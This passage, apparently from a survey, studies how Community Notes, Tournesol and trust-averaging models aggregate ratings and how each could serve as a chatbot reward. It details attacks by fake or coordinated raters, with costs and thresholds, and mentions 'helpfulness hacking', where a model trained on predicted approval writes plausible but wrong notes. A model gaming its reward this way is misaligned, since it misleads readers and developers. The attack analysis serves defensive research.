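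Real people can use the same trick. Suppose one of A's raters passes for a member of B, and the other five pretend to dislike Z and give it a 0. Z then scores 0, X scores 0.25, and group A gets its favorite. Every account belongs to a real person, so the identity checks from the section on PGP would not catch this.

### Synthetic consensus

Selvam and colleagues studied whether attackers could do this to the real algorithm. An account's viewpoint depends only on its past ratings, so a group can build accounts that seem to disagree with one another and then have them all approve the same note, which the researchers call synthetic consensus. In a simulation, a group tried to spread the viewpoints of 100 such accounts evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and they ended up between −0.4 and 0.4.

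The researchers used X's public data up to late January 2025, which holds 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and did not interact with the live site. For each note less than two weeks old (X fixes the status of older notes), they estimated how many extra ratings would raise its quality above 0.40. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings. The middle column uses the viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached, and the last column uses the full range found among real users.

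| Note's quality before the attack | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7%, but 7.0% is probably the better estimate because it relies only on viewpoints that the simulation achieved. In either case, the attack did not work on notes that most raters had clearly rejected. It works best on notes close to the threshold, some of which may deserve to pass.

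The estimated cost is $30.50 per note. Each of the ten accounts needs a phone number, at $3 for a month of service, and the ten votes take about 50 cents' worth of someone's time. This leaves out the work of building the accounts' histories, which in the simulation meant rating 100 notes per account and would add about $50 for all ten at the same hourly wage. But an attacker could reuse the accounts. Either way, the cost is small for anyone with a political or commercial interest in a post that millions of people will see.

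The analysis also found that a "Not Helpful" vote can raise a note's quality, even without fake accounts. In the earlier table, the note that only one side rated, with raters at 0.5 who all approved, has a quality of 0.28. Suppose someone at 1, further out on the same side, rates it "Not Helpful". The low rating pulls down the far end of the line. The line still rises toward that side, but less steeply, so its height at zero, which is the note's quality, goes up to 0.33. A "Helpful" vote from the same person would have raised it only to 0.29. The algorithm now predicts higher ratings from the other side than before, although nobody from that side has rated the note.

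### Asking a sample of raters

These results cover only the core of the algorithm, and X has other safeguards. The most direct is a search for accounts that keep rating the same notes in the same way, which becomes more effective the more often an attacker reuses the same accounts. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to gather more ratings. The rule about four "Helpful" ratings from each side prevents the one-sided case above, but it does little against attackers who already have accounts on both sides.

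Selvam and colleagues looked for a way to make the attack expensive without excluding honest volunteers. Stricter identity checks would exclude some volunteers, and a higher threshold would delay good notes. The best option they found was to stop attackers from choosing which notes they rate. If only a random 1% of raters could vote on any given note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts to get ten into the sample, which would raise the cost from about $30 to about $3,000.

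X has deployed a softer version. Everyone can still rate any note, but X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. The algorithm calculates a second quality score from these requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. The hundredfold increase comes from the cost model, not from a test of this check, so the real effect may be smaller.

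Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X's program, and a fifth was an intern there. That allowed them to fix the problem before publishing it, but it also gives them an interest in presenting the fix as sufficient. Outsiders can check the core results because X publishes its code and ratings.

For reward models, this defense is easy to apply when a developer hires raters, because the developer already decides who sees which responses. An attacker among the hired raters can't direct ten accounts to the same prompt. A chatbot that learns from its users' votes lacks this protection. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, for example, the attacker both wrote the prompts and cast the votes.

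### Blocking a good note

Bridging gives each side something close to a veto, so attackers can also use it to suppress responses. In the nine-rater example, suppose a response needs a score of 0.4 to be shown. If two fake accounts pose as members of B and give Z a 0, the score of this compromise response falls from 0.6 to 0.36, and it is no longer shown.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings and set each note's true quality themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. A typical run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as on the real site.

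The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. It usually missed more than 40% of the notes that deserved publication, and more than 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of the notes it published fell short of the standard. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3% of the good ones, so much of the problem probably comes from missing ratings. Many of the errors were also minor. With honest raters and no polarization, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

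Then the researchers added raters who marked good notes as unhelpful. When these raters made up about 12% of the total, the algorithm published no good notes. X has a filter that drops people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time, and it caught most of the bad raters when there were few of them. But above 12%, they shifted the outcomes, so their ratings no longer looked wrong.

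Saboteurs who targeted only notes of one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. In polarized populations, as few as 5% of raters could be enough to suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes.

About 1.15 million accounts have rated notes on X, so disabling the whole system by corrupting 12% of raters would take nearly 140,000 accounts. Removing a single note takes far fewer. Selvam and colleagues found that many published notes could fall back below the threshold after only a handful of ratings each.

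### Agreement that doesn't last

Publishing a note changes who rates it. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them (10.0%), but 30.2% of those later lost their status and were no longer shown.

In the hours after a note appeared, ratings came in 39% faster on average, and 90% faster for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were positive. People who had often agreed with the note's author became more supportive, and people who had often disagreed became more negative. The second group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period, but their opposition mattered a great deal because the algorithm's scores depend on agreement across viewpoints. When the researchers ran the algorithm again without that group's ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

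Chuai and colleagues conclude that most disappearances reflect polarized or strategic rating, not poor notes. The evidence also allows another reading.

A note may pass at first because few opponents have seen it, in which case the system corrects itself by removing the note later. Excluding the ratings of likely opponents would also raise almost any note's score. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate personal bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and organized manipulation.

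Whatever the cause, the instability varies with a note's topic and the politics of the post's author. Notes about politics and health were more likely to disappear than notes about science and the economy. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning ones. The order in which ratings arrive could therefore matter for a reward model, because a developer who stops collecting ratings early may train it on agreement that more ratings would have undone.

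### Giving some raters more influence

The standard algorithm corrects for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, and then lets everyone count equally toward a note's quality. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\rho_u$ measures how closely the rater's scores follow the notes' quality after the corrections. Someone who rates at random, or purely by political side, gets a $\rho_u$ near zero and has little effect on the quality scores. The standard algorithm is the case where $\rho_u$ is 1 for everyone.

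The researchers tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes with many ratings, the new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as the standard one. No independent measure of a note's quality exists, so accuracy here means how close a score is to the one the note settles on once it has plenty of ratings. Simulated attacks moved the targeted notes' scores substantially less under the new method than under the standard one. In fully synthetic data, a randomly chosen good rater had a higher $\rho_u$ than a randomly chosen bad one more than 94% of the time.

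In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) worry about any system that rewards raters for agreeing with the outcome. Since September 2022, X has required contributors to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdicts. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and their political match with a note fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

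The researchers suspect this happened because people began to rate as they expected the majority to, though they may instead have become fairer. Minority raters also moved away from controversial topics, where they were more likely to guess the majority's rating wrong. X loosened its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so the change in policy may not be the only cause.

Their alternative gives each rater a weight of $1/\hat\sigma_u^2$, where $\hat\sigma_u^2$ is the average squared gap between the person's ratings and the model's predictions of them. A rater who always disagrees with the majority in a predictable way keeps full influence. This weighting lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%, and the median error by 28%. The typical rating became much easier to predict, but the large errors mostly remained.

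The two proposals conflict. Goyal and colleagues argue that consistency is a poor sign of quality, because a partisan who approves everything from one side is perfectly consistent. Alimohammadi and colleagues could reply that a rater who follows the quality scores is still agreeing with other people, since those scores come from everyone's ratings. The choice between the proposals depends on whether predictable partisans or silenced dissenters are the greater danger.

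Both methods produce a global trust score for each rater without raters vouching for one another. Both are also vulnerable to attackers who behave well for a while, like the spies in the EigenTrust simulations. An account built to fit the model's predictions would look both consistent and sensitive to quality, so by the time an attacker used it, it could have more influence than an honest but erratic volunteer.

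### Minorities off the main axis

The algorithm describes each rater's viewpoint with a single number, for good reasons. Goyal and colleagues note that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes, which is too few to estimate several numbers reliably. Selvam and colleagues add that extra dimensions might pick up differences in tone or humor, in which case a note would need approval from both people who like jokes and people who don't.

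Bridging protects a minority only if its disagreement with others follows the main divide between raters. Suppose 90% of raters approve of a note and 10% reject it. If the 10% are the only raters from the other political side, the note's quality is 0.19, as in the earlier table, and X doesn't show it. If the 10% are a religious minority spread evenly across both political sides, the quality is 0.49 and X shows the note, even though just as many raters objected. Truong and colleagues name race, gender, age and class as other divisions that a single number can miss.

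Requiring agreement also keeps most notes from appearing. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, X had rated 7.9% of notes helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before publication, by which time most people who will see a post have seen it. They also cite a study in which readers were never shown an accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts that had one. Because bridging measures agreement, an accurate note can fail if one side doesn't want to hear it.

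The missing notes are probably about the most divisive subjects. *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, by Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, examined 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking but could also push down links about controversial topics. A recipe can please both sides more easily than an article about abortion. The paper suggests that systems ranking many topics together should take the topic into account.

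This problem is smaller for a chatbot, because the user chooses the topic and the reward compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward could still favor answers that change the subject or say very little. And a chatbot can't leave a question waiting for more ratings, so it needs a rule for when no answer has support from both sides.

### Bridging as a training reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes, propose reinforcement learning from community feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. The method would train language models to write notes that people who usually disagree would rate as helpful. A reward model would first predict how various types of users would rate a draft. The system would then calculate the quality score those ratings would produce and use it as the reward. People would still rate every finished note,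 so the predicted scores would affect what the model writes but not what X publishes.

The paper is a proposal and reports no training results. It warns that a model that maximizes predicted approval may settle on a bland style that offends nobody. The model may also learn "helpfulness hacking", which means writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. To prevent blandness, the paper suggests also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. For accuracy, it suggests AI tools that help raters check a note's claims.

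The same idea could work for chatbots in general. A developer would fit each rater's reward as

$$r_u(x,y) = q(x,y) + f_u\, g(x,y)$$

where $q$ is a quality function that counts equally for everyone and $g$ measures which side a response favors. This is close to LoRe, with two shared functions and one personal weight. The difference comes afterwards, when the developer drops $g$ and trains the chatbot on $q$ alone. The result is a single reward for everyone, but one that a large group can't dominate just by being large. The "Not Helpful" paradox is a warning here. If only one side has rated responses of a certain kind, $q$ includes a guess about the other side's opinion, and training would push the chatbot toward whatever responses that guess overrates.

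*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its reward comes from citations, which is closer to pooling. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a goal more like bridging. It rewards a model for framing political topics in a balanced way and gives no reward for unhelpful answers, so the model can't succeed by avoiding the question. But another language model judges the balance, and no one asks people on either side whether they approve.

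There is better evidence that language models can write notes with broad appeal even without such training. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, so the notes did well across the political spectrum mainly in the sense that no group rated them below the human notes.

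The AI's notes were published less often than human notes (13% against 18%). X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had slightly higher quality scores than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

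Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer a bridging target for chatbots' answers to political questions. They start with the answers that can't gain approval on one side without losing some on the other. Among these, they choose the one whose approval is most equal:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} |s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)|$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval and $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the set of answers that passed the first step. In the nine-rater example, this picks Z. The advertisement W has equal approval too, since both groups give it 0, but the first step removes it because Z is better for everyone.

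The sides differ from issue to issue. For each of 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, the researchers asked people a standard survey question and grouped them by their answers. This avoids forcing every dispute onto one political axis, though someone still has to choose the question. The sides are also easy to fake on an open site, because an attacker could claim to hold either view.

7,434 Americans rated answers from five AI models. On every issue, at least one answer had high approval from both sides. The most reliable format was a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and it was less than 10% below what people gave an answer written entirely for their own side. In the nine-rater example, the compromise gave group A 0.6 instead of 1, a much larger drop, so real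 disagreements about how a chatbot should answer may be milder than the example suggests.

The study deliberately left out purely factual disputes. For example, it asked whether people favored a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing. On a question of fact, an answer that both sides approve of equally could still be wrong.

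## Tournesol: a trust graph that feeds one shared score

Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos, uses both a trust graph and a pooled score. Trust spreads from person to person, as in EigenTrust, but it starts from one seed for the whole site and feeds one public score per video. Contributors choose two videos and move a slider to show which one the site should recommend more widely. According to *Tournesol*, the 2023 description of the system, contributors are meant to put themselves in the algorithm's place when they answer. They are choosing for the public, so it makes sense to combine their answers into one score.

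Solidago, the software behind the site, works in six steps. Tournesol's *Pipeline* lists them with their default settings.

1. Give each contributor a trust score, based on their email address and on vouches from others.
2. Fit a preference model to each contributor's own comparisons.
3. Decide how much each contributor's vote counts on each video.
4. Put everyone's scores on a common scale.
5. Combine the scores for each video, using a low quantile instead of an average.
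6. Convert the result to a number no higher than 100.

### Starting from an email address

The trusted seed consists of people with email addresses at institutions where an attacker would struggle to create many accounts, such as the Swiss university EPFL (epfl.ch) or the World Health Organization (who.int). These people start with a trust score of 0.8, while people with Gmail or Proton addresses start at 0.

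Contributors can then vouch that another contributor is human and uses no other active account on the site. As with a PGP signature, vouching for someone doesn't imply trust in their judgment.

An algorithm called LipschiTrust spreads the trust. It sets the score of person $m$ at

$$t_m = \min\left\{\,p_m + 0.8\sum_{n \text{ vouches for } m}\frac{t_n}{v_n+5},\;\; 1\right\}$$

where $p_m$ is the starting trust (0.8 or 0) and $v_n$ is the number of people $n$ has vouched for. The algorithm starts with everyone at $p_m$ and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

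The 5 represents a "sink", an imaginary account that absorbs as much trust as five real people would. Under EigenTrust, someone who vouches for five people instead of one cuts the first person's share by 80%, which discourages vouching. With the sink, a fully trusted person gives 0.13 to a contact if they vouch for only one, or 0.08 to each if they vouch for five, a cut of only 40%.

The cap at 1 prevents popular people from accumulating power. If a thousand fully trusted fans each vouched for the same YouTuber and nobody else, the YouTuber's score would be 133 without the cap. Tournesol's builders wrote a new algorithm because they found no variant of EigenTrust that guaranteed a limit on one person's influence. They prove that adding person $n$'s vouches changes everyone's trust scores by a total of at most

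$$\frac{0.8}{1-0.8}\,t_n = 4\,t_n$$

where $t_n$ is the person's trust before their vouches count. The reason is that $n$ can pass on at most 0.8 of that trust, the recipients can pass on at most 0.8 of what they get, and 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … adds up to 4.

In the earlier examples, A6 mistakenly vouched for the fake account F1. If A6 is fully trusted and has also vouched for the other five members of group A, F1 gets a trust score of 0.8/11, or about 0.07. F1 and all the fakes behind it can have a combined score of at most 0.36, about a third of one fully trusted person's, however many fakes there are.

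### A small vote for accounts without trust

If votes counted only in proportion to trust, most people with ordinary email addresses would have no say. Solidago therefore counts each vote at the person's trust score or at a shared minimum, whichever is higher. It sets the minimum separately for each video, so that the extra weight it hands out comes to no more than

$$2 + 0.1 \times (\text{total trust of the people who rated the video})$$

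If the nine honest raters are fully trusted and the seven fakes have no trust, the extra weight is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9, and each fake's vote counts for 0.41. Seven hundred fakes would get 0.004 each, still 2.9 in total.

A6's mistaken vouch makes no difference here, because F1 would get 0.41 without it. A single vouch makes no difference to an honest newcomer here either. Vouches matter when many untrusted accounts push the minimum toward zero, because an honest person with vouches then keeps a vote that those accounts can't dilute.

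Contributors may keep their ratings private, which matters to someone judging a video that criticizes their employer or government. But Solidago gives private ratings half the weight of public ones because outsiders can't audit them, and this halves the influence of the people with the most to fear from speaking openly.

### From sliders to a common scale

Tournesol originally fitted the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that one item simply wins. That wasted information from the slider, because leaving it in the middle had no effect on the scores, although the contributor probably meant that the two videos were equally good. The current model sets the probability of slider position $r$, from −1 to 1, in proportion to

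$$e^{\,r(\theta_a-\theta_b)}$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the contributor's own scores for the videos. A one-point lead predicts an average position of 0.31, and a five-point lead predicts 0.80. A slider left in the middle now pulls the two scores together.

People also use the slider differently. *Tournesol*, the project's founding paper from 2021, compares two contributors who had rated similar videos, one staying near the middle of the slider and the other using the extremes. The scaling step uses videos that several people have scored to stretch or shrink each person's scores to match. This removes differences in overall style, but a person who feels strongly about one video can still give it an unusually high or low score. At most 100 active contributors serve as the reference for everyone else.

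### A pull toward zero

Solidago also pulls each video's score toward zero, so that a few ratings can't produce an extreme result. The 2021 version shows how this works. With the individual scores $\theta_n$ fixed, it chose the public score $\rho$ that minimized

$$\sum_n w_n\,|\theta_n-\rho| + \nu\rho^2$$

where $w_n$ is the weight of contributor $n$ and $\nu$ sets the strength of the pull. The first term alone would give the weighted median. Each person pulls on the score with a fixed force $w_n$, however far away their own score is, so raters above the median gain nothing by exaggerating upward. The paper called this "one voter, one unit force". It also admitted that the theorem linking the method to honest voting didn't quite apply to Tournesol, because contributors compare videos rather than scoring each one separately.

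A stronger pull makes the public score more resilient but less accurate. Suppose several people all score a video at 3, and each has a weight of 0.75, which in 2021 took nine comparisons involving that video. With $\nu = 1$, one such person can raise the public score only to 0.38, and it takes eight to reach 3. Doubling $\nu$ halves how far one attacker can move the score, but the video then needs sixteen honest raters to reach the 3 they all gave it.

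### How a minority can block a response

Solidago now targets the 20% quantile instead of the median, so a video's score is roughly the level that the least favorable fifth of the votes fall below. This favors consensus, since a video scores well only if about 80% of the voting weight supports it.

The table applies this rule to the nine raters and four responses, leaving out the pull toward zero. The seven fakes, which all support the advertisement W, hold 2.9 of the 11.9 votes, or 24%.

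| Response | Weighted mean, honest raters | Weighted mean with fakes | 20% quantile, honest raters | 20% quantile with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 |
| W | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Without fakes, the quantile picks the compromise Z, as bridging does. It doesn't require sorting people into groups, so it protects any minority larger than a fifth, whatever its members have in common.

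With a mean, limiting the fakes' votes would be enough, since the advertisement comes last and X still wins. But under the quantile, the fakes can pull Z down to 0 and leave all four responses tied, because they hold more than a fifth of the weight. Three fakes with 0.97 votes each would have been enough to do this. Two honest raters could do the same, since two out of nine is 22%.

The fakes' share falls as more trusted people rate a response:

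| Fully trusted raters | Most weight untrusted accounts can have | Their share of the vote | Can they block a response that every trusted rater supports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 68% | Yes |
| 3 | 2.3 | 43% | Yes |
| 9 | 2.9 | 24% | Yes |
| 14 | 3.4 | 19.5% | No |
| 100 | 12 | 11% | No |

As the trusted pool grows very large, the fakes' share approaches 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Fakes then can't block a response alone, but they can help honest opponents block it. If blocking a response normally takes opposition from 20% of trusted raters, it would take only 12% with the fakes' help.

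Most videos on Tournesol probably fall in the vulnerable range. By August 2023, contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons of over 27,000 videos, so the average video had appeared in about ten comparisons. Some would have come from the same person, so a typical video is unlikely to have had fourteen fully trusted raters.

Promoting a bad video is much harder than blocking a good one. To lift the advertisement above 0, the fakes need more than 80% of the vote, and one fully trusted rater who gives it a 0 prevents that. If no trusted person has rated it, the fakes can have at most two votes in total, and the pull toward zero keeps its score low. This asymmetry is sensible for a recommender, which has plenty of other videos to show, but a blocked compromise does more harm in a chatbot, which has to answer every question.

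### Who chooses the seed

Tournesol's managers choose the trusted email domains by hand. They publish the list and say that future work should find a secure way for the community to govern it. They call a system that accepts only these addresses "very exclusive", because most people don't have such an address, so Tournesol also uses vouching.

Even with this remedy, outsiders need more vouches than people with trusted email addresses. Tournesol's *Trust propagation* confirms that even people with trusted addresses start at 0.8 and need vouches to reach 1. If each vouch comes from someone who has a score of 0.8 and has vouched for nobody else, it is worth 0.107. Someone with an EPFL address then needs two vouches for full trust, while someone with a Gmail address needs ten.

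The shared minimum helps outsiders as long as nobody abuses it. Suppose A's six raters are fully trusted and B's three raters have no trust. B's raters share an extra weight of 2.6, so each gets 0.87 of a vote and together they hold 30% of the total. They can still block X, and Z wins. Now suppose someone, not necessarily one of A's raters, adds seven fake accounts that support X. Ten untrusted accounts now share the same 2.6, so B's share of the vote drops from 30% to 9%. B can no longer block X, which wins with a score of 1.

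The email rule also depends on each institution's security. LipschiTrust limits the damage from one account's vouches, but someone who controls a trusted domain can create many accounts that each start at 0.8. The founding paper notes this risk, which is one reason personal websites don't qualify.

Proof of identity also doesn't make the contributors representative. The founders expected young, technology-minded men to be overrepresented and considered giving more voting power to people from underrepresented groups. They also considered giving experts more power on subjects such as vaccination. If contributors reported their own demographic details, an attacker could easily exploit the first idea by claiming whatever background carried the most weight.

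### If each user chose their own seed

Someone whose community has no trusted institution might prefer trust to start from people they know. LipschiTrust could do this by giving the initial trust of 0.8 to the people they pick, but the rest of Solidago would need different settings.

Suppose B1 is her own seed, the three B raters have vouched only for one another, and no one else has vouched for them. B1's trust score is 0.82, and B2 and B3 get 0.11 each. These scores add up to just over 1, but the rule still allows at least 2 votes of extra weight, shared among everyone with little or no trust. The seven fakes would hold 34% of the vote and could block every response. Removing the extra weight prevents this, but B1's own vote then makes up 79% of the total, so the result mostly reflects her own opinion.

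This happens because LipschiTrust passes on trust sparingly. It was built to confirm that accounts belong to separate people, which requires evidence from several sources for each user. A personal version would work better with a seed of perhaps twenty people, though many users wouldn't want to choose them.

There is also less reason to personalize trust in identity than trust in judgment. Whether an account belongs to a real person with no other account is a matter of fact, but users who agree on who is real may still reasonably want different advice. Tournesol allows for some of these differences by letting contributors rate videos on nine optional qualities, such as reliability and entertainment value. Users can then set how much each quality matters in their own recommendations, which are still based on the same voters for everyone.

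Personal seeds would also remove the public score, which anyone can now check against the published ratings. Solidago would have to repeat the later steps for every user, and in 2023 the whole system ran on a modest four-core server.

### From videos to chatbots

Tournesol is still running but remains small. In August 2023 it had over 7,000 contributors and gained more than 2,000 comparisons a week. In May 2026 its Firefox extension, which shows recommendations on YouTube, had 1,707 users, and Tournesol was still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens". The Firefox figure leaves out people who use the Chrome version or only the website, so we can't compare it directly with the 2023 figures.

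As of December 2026, no developer has publicly reported training a language model on Tournesol's judgments. The project's researchers have instead worked on the mathematics that such a model would need. Unlike a reward model, Tournesol's preference models can't score new items.

Adding that ability can break the basic guarantee that when a person says they prefer one response to another, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) points out that many widely used models, including language models, lack this guarantee.

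For example, suppose a reward model scores responses only by how detailed they are, and responses a, b and c have detail levels of 2, 1 and 0. The model starts with a weight of −0.1 on detail, so c ranks first. A rater then says that a is better than b, and training raises the weight to 0.1. Response b's score rises from −0.1 to 0.1 and passes c's, even though the rater only said that b was worse than a. A rater trying to lower a response's ranking could therefore raise it.

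Fageot and colleagues identify conditions on the features under which a model can score new items and still keep the guarantee. In their experiments, such models were also more accurate, especially when data were limited. For models that don't meet those conditions, *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) shows that many methods share a weaker property, which concerns the gap between the two compared responses. In the example, a's lead over b does grow, from −0.1 to 0.1. No voting rule can correct for inhumane working conditions, and the paper also cautions developers against using preference data from annotators who work in them.

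Chatbots usually collect many more single ratings, such as a thumbs-up, than comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. In simulations with a fixed budget for feedback, using both worked better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system asked for comparisons among the items likely to rank highest. The paper names language models as a possible application, but its tests used synthetic data.

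A developer could apply Solidago's voting rule to raters' fitted reward functions. Every rater would then have a predicted score for every response, so all the trusted raters would count in each vote, instead of only the few who had seen that response. With a hundred fully trusted raters, untrusted accounts would hold at most 11% of the vote on any response, too little to block one that all the trusted raters liked. But someone who had made only a few comparisons would also get a vote on every response, based mostly on the model's predictions of their preferences.

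## When mutual trust turns into a shared judgment

Tournesol's public score depends on a trusted seed that someone has to choose. Some theorists think a group can do without one. If everyone keeps adjusting their opinions toward those of the people they trust, they may all end up with the same opinion. A developer could then build a single reward from personal trust alone, without having to choose between one score for everyone and a separate score for each user.

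### Averaging until everyone agrees

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the standard model in 1974. Each person divides one unit of trust among themselves and others. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with a trust-weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

$$x_i^{(t+1)} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,x_j^{(t)}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s trust that goes to $j$, and $x_j^{(t)}$ is $j$'s opinion after $t$ rounds.

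Suppose that, among the same nine raters, each member of group A gives 0.9 of their trust to group A and 0.1 to group B, while each member of group B gives 0.7 to group B and 0.3 to group A. Each rater splits each share equally among that group's members. The compromise Z stays at 0.6 throughout because every rater starts with that score for it, but the other scores change.

| Rounds | A's score for X | B's score for X | B's score for Y | B's top response |
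|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Y |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Y |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Z |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.41 | Z |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.35 | X |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | X |

In the end everyone scores X at 0.75, Z at 0.6 and Y at 0.25. These are averages of the original ratings, with a weight of 0.75 on group A and 0.25 on group B. Another round would leave these weights unchanged, because A keeps 0.9 of its 0.75 and receives 0.3 of B's 0.25, which again makes 0.75.

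Group B has a third of the raters but only a quarter of the influence. Influence here depends only on how much trust each group gives the other, not on group size. Pooling is the special case in which everyone trusts all nine raters equally, so A gives B a third of its trust and B gives A two thirds.

B can also gain by reporting less trust in A. If its raters lower that trust from 0.3 to 0.1, the groups have equal influence and Z wins. If they lower it below about 0.07, Y wins for everyone. So the method isn't strategyproof even when all the ratings are honest, because raters can misreport their trust.

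### When people don't end up agreeing

Golub and Jackson (2010) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that the averaging settles on one opinion if a chain of trust runs from every person to every other and opinions don't cycle. For example, two people who each trust only the other will swap opinions forever. This can't happen in a connected group if at least one person keeps some trust in their own view.

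If groups A and B trust only themselves, A stays with X and B with Y. A newcomer who trusts both groups equally gets the compromise but has no influence on either group.

Agreement can also take a long time. If A gave B only 0.01 and B gave A 0.03, the final scores would be the same as in the table, but the gap between the groups would shrink by only 4% per round instead of 40%. Halving the gap would take 17 rounds. Golub and Jackson note that divided societies generally converge slowly, so people may still disagree when the facts change or a decision is due.

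People may also hold on to their first view. Suppose each rater, in every round, gives a weight of 0.2 to their original rating and 0.8 to the trust-weighted average. Group A's score for X then settles at 0.85, while group B's scores settle at 0.46 for X and 0.54 for Y. A gets X and B gets Z, however many rounds they continue. This calculation is the same as restarting trust at the person who asks, as in the section on EigenTrust and EigenKarma, so the scores stay personal.

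### How a closed cluster takes over

Without restarts, one mistake can give an attacker control over everyone, as it would under EigenTrust. Suppose A6 moves a tenth of their trust to the fake account F1, and the seven fakes trust only one another. The advertisement W overtakes X in A1's scores after about 45 rounds. If the averaging continues indefinitely, W scores 1 for all nine honest raters and everything else scores 0. Group B is affected too because it trusts group A.

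Golub and Jackson's general result is that when members of a closed group trust nobody outside it, the people outside end up with no influence. The size of the mistake affects only how long this takes. If A6 gave F1 one hundredth of their trust, the takeover would take about 450 rounds.

A closed group can consist of real raters, or even just one. If an honest rater trusts only herself and everyone else trusts her even slightly, directly or through others, then in the model everyone ends up with her ratings, just as they would with an attacker's.

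This doesn't happen if the raters keep some weight on their original ratings. With a weight of 0.2, A1 ends with a score of 0.04 for the advertisement and A6 with 0.12. But then the group no longer reaches a shared judgment, and a shared judgment was the reason for averaging repeatedly.

### When the shared opinion is right

Agreement is more valuable when the shared answer is correct. Golub and Jackson study a question with a correct numerical answer, where each person's first guess has an independent random error that averages zero. In a large crowd, a plain average would cancel these errors almost completely. Repeated averaging also converges to the correct answer as the crowd grows if and only if the most influential person's share of influence shrinks toward zero.

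That condition is easy to break. Suppose a million people each give a leader 1% of their trust and keep the rest for themselves, and the leader gives 1% to all of them combined. The leader ends up with half of the influence. If the leader gives away only 0.1%, the share rises to 91%. Although nobody trusts the leader very much, the leader's influence stays large because the leader trusts others even less, so the leader's error never averages out.

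Influence can also build up indirectly. Suppose people stand in a line, and each gives 90% of their trust to the person in front and 10% to the person behind. The person at the head has no one in front, so they keep the 90%. They end up with about 89% of the influence, although only one other person trusts them directly. A developer who checked only how much direct trust each rater received would miss this.

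Golub and Jackson prove that a society avoids these problems if no small group receives vastly more trust than it gives out and small groups spread some of their trust across the rest of society. How quickly people agree does not indicate how accurate they are. If everyone trusts one person completely, they agree after a single round and all repeat that person's error.

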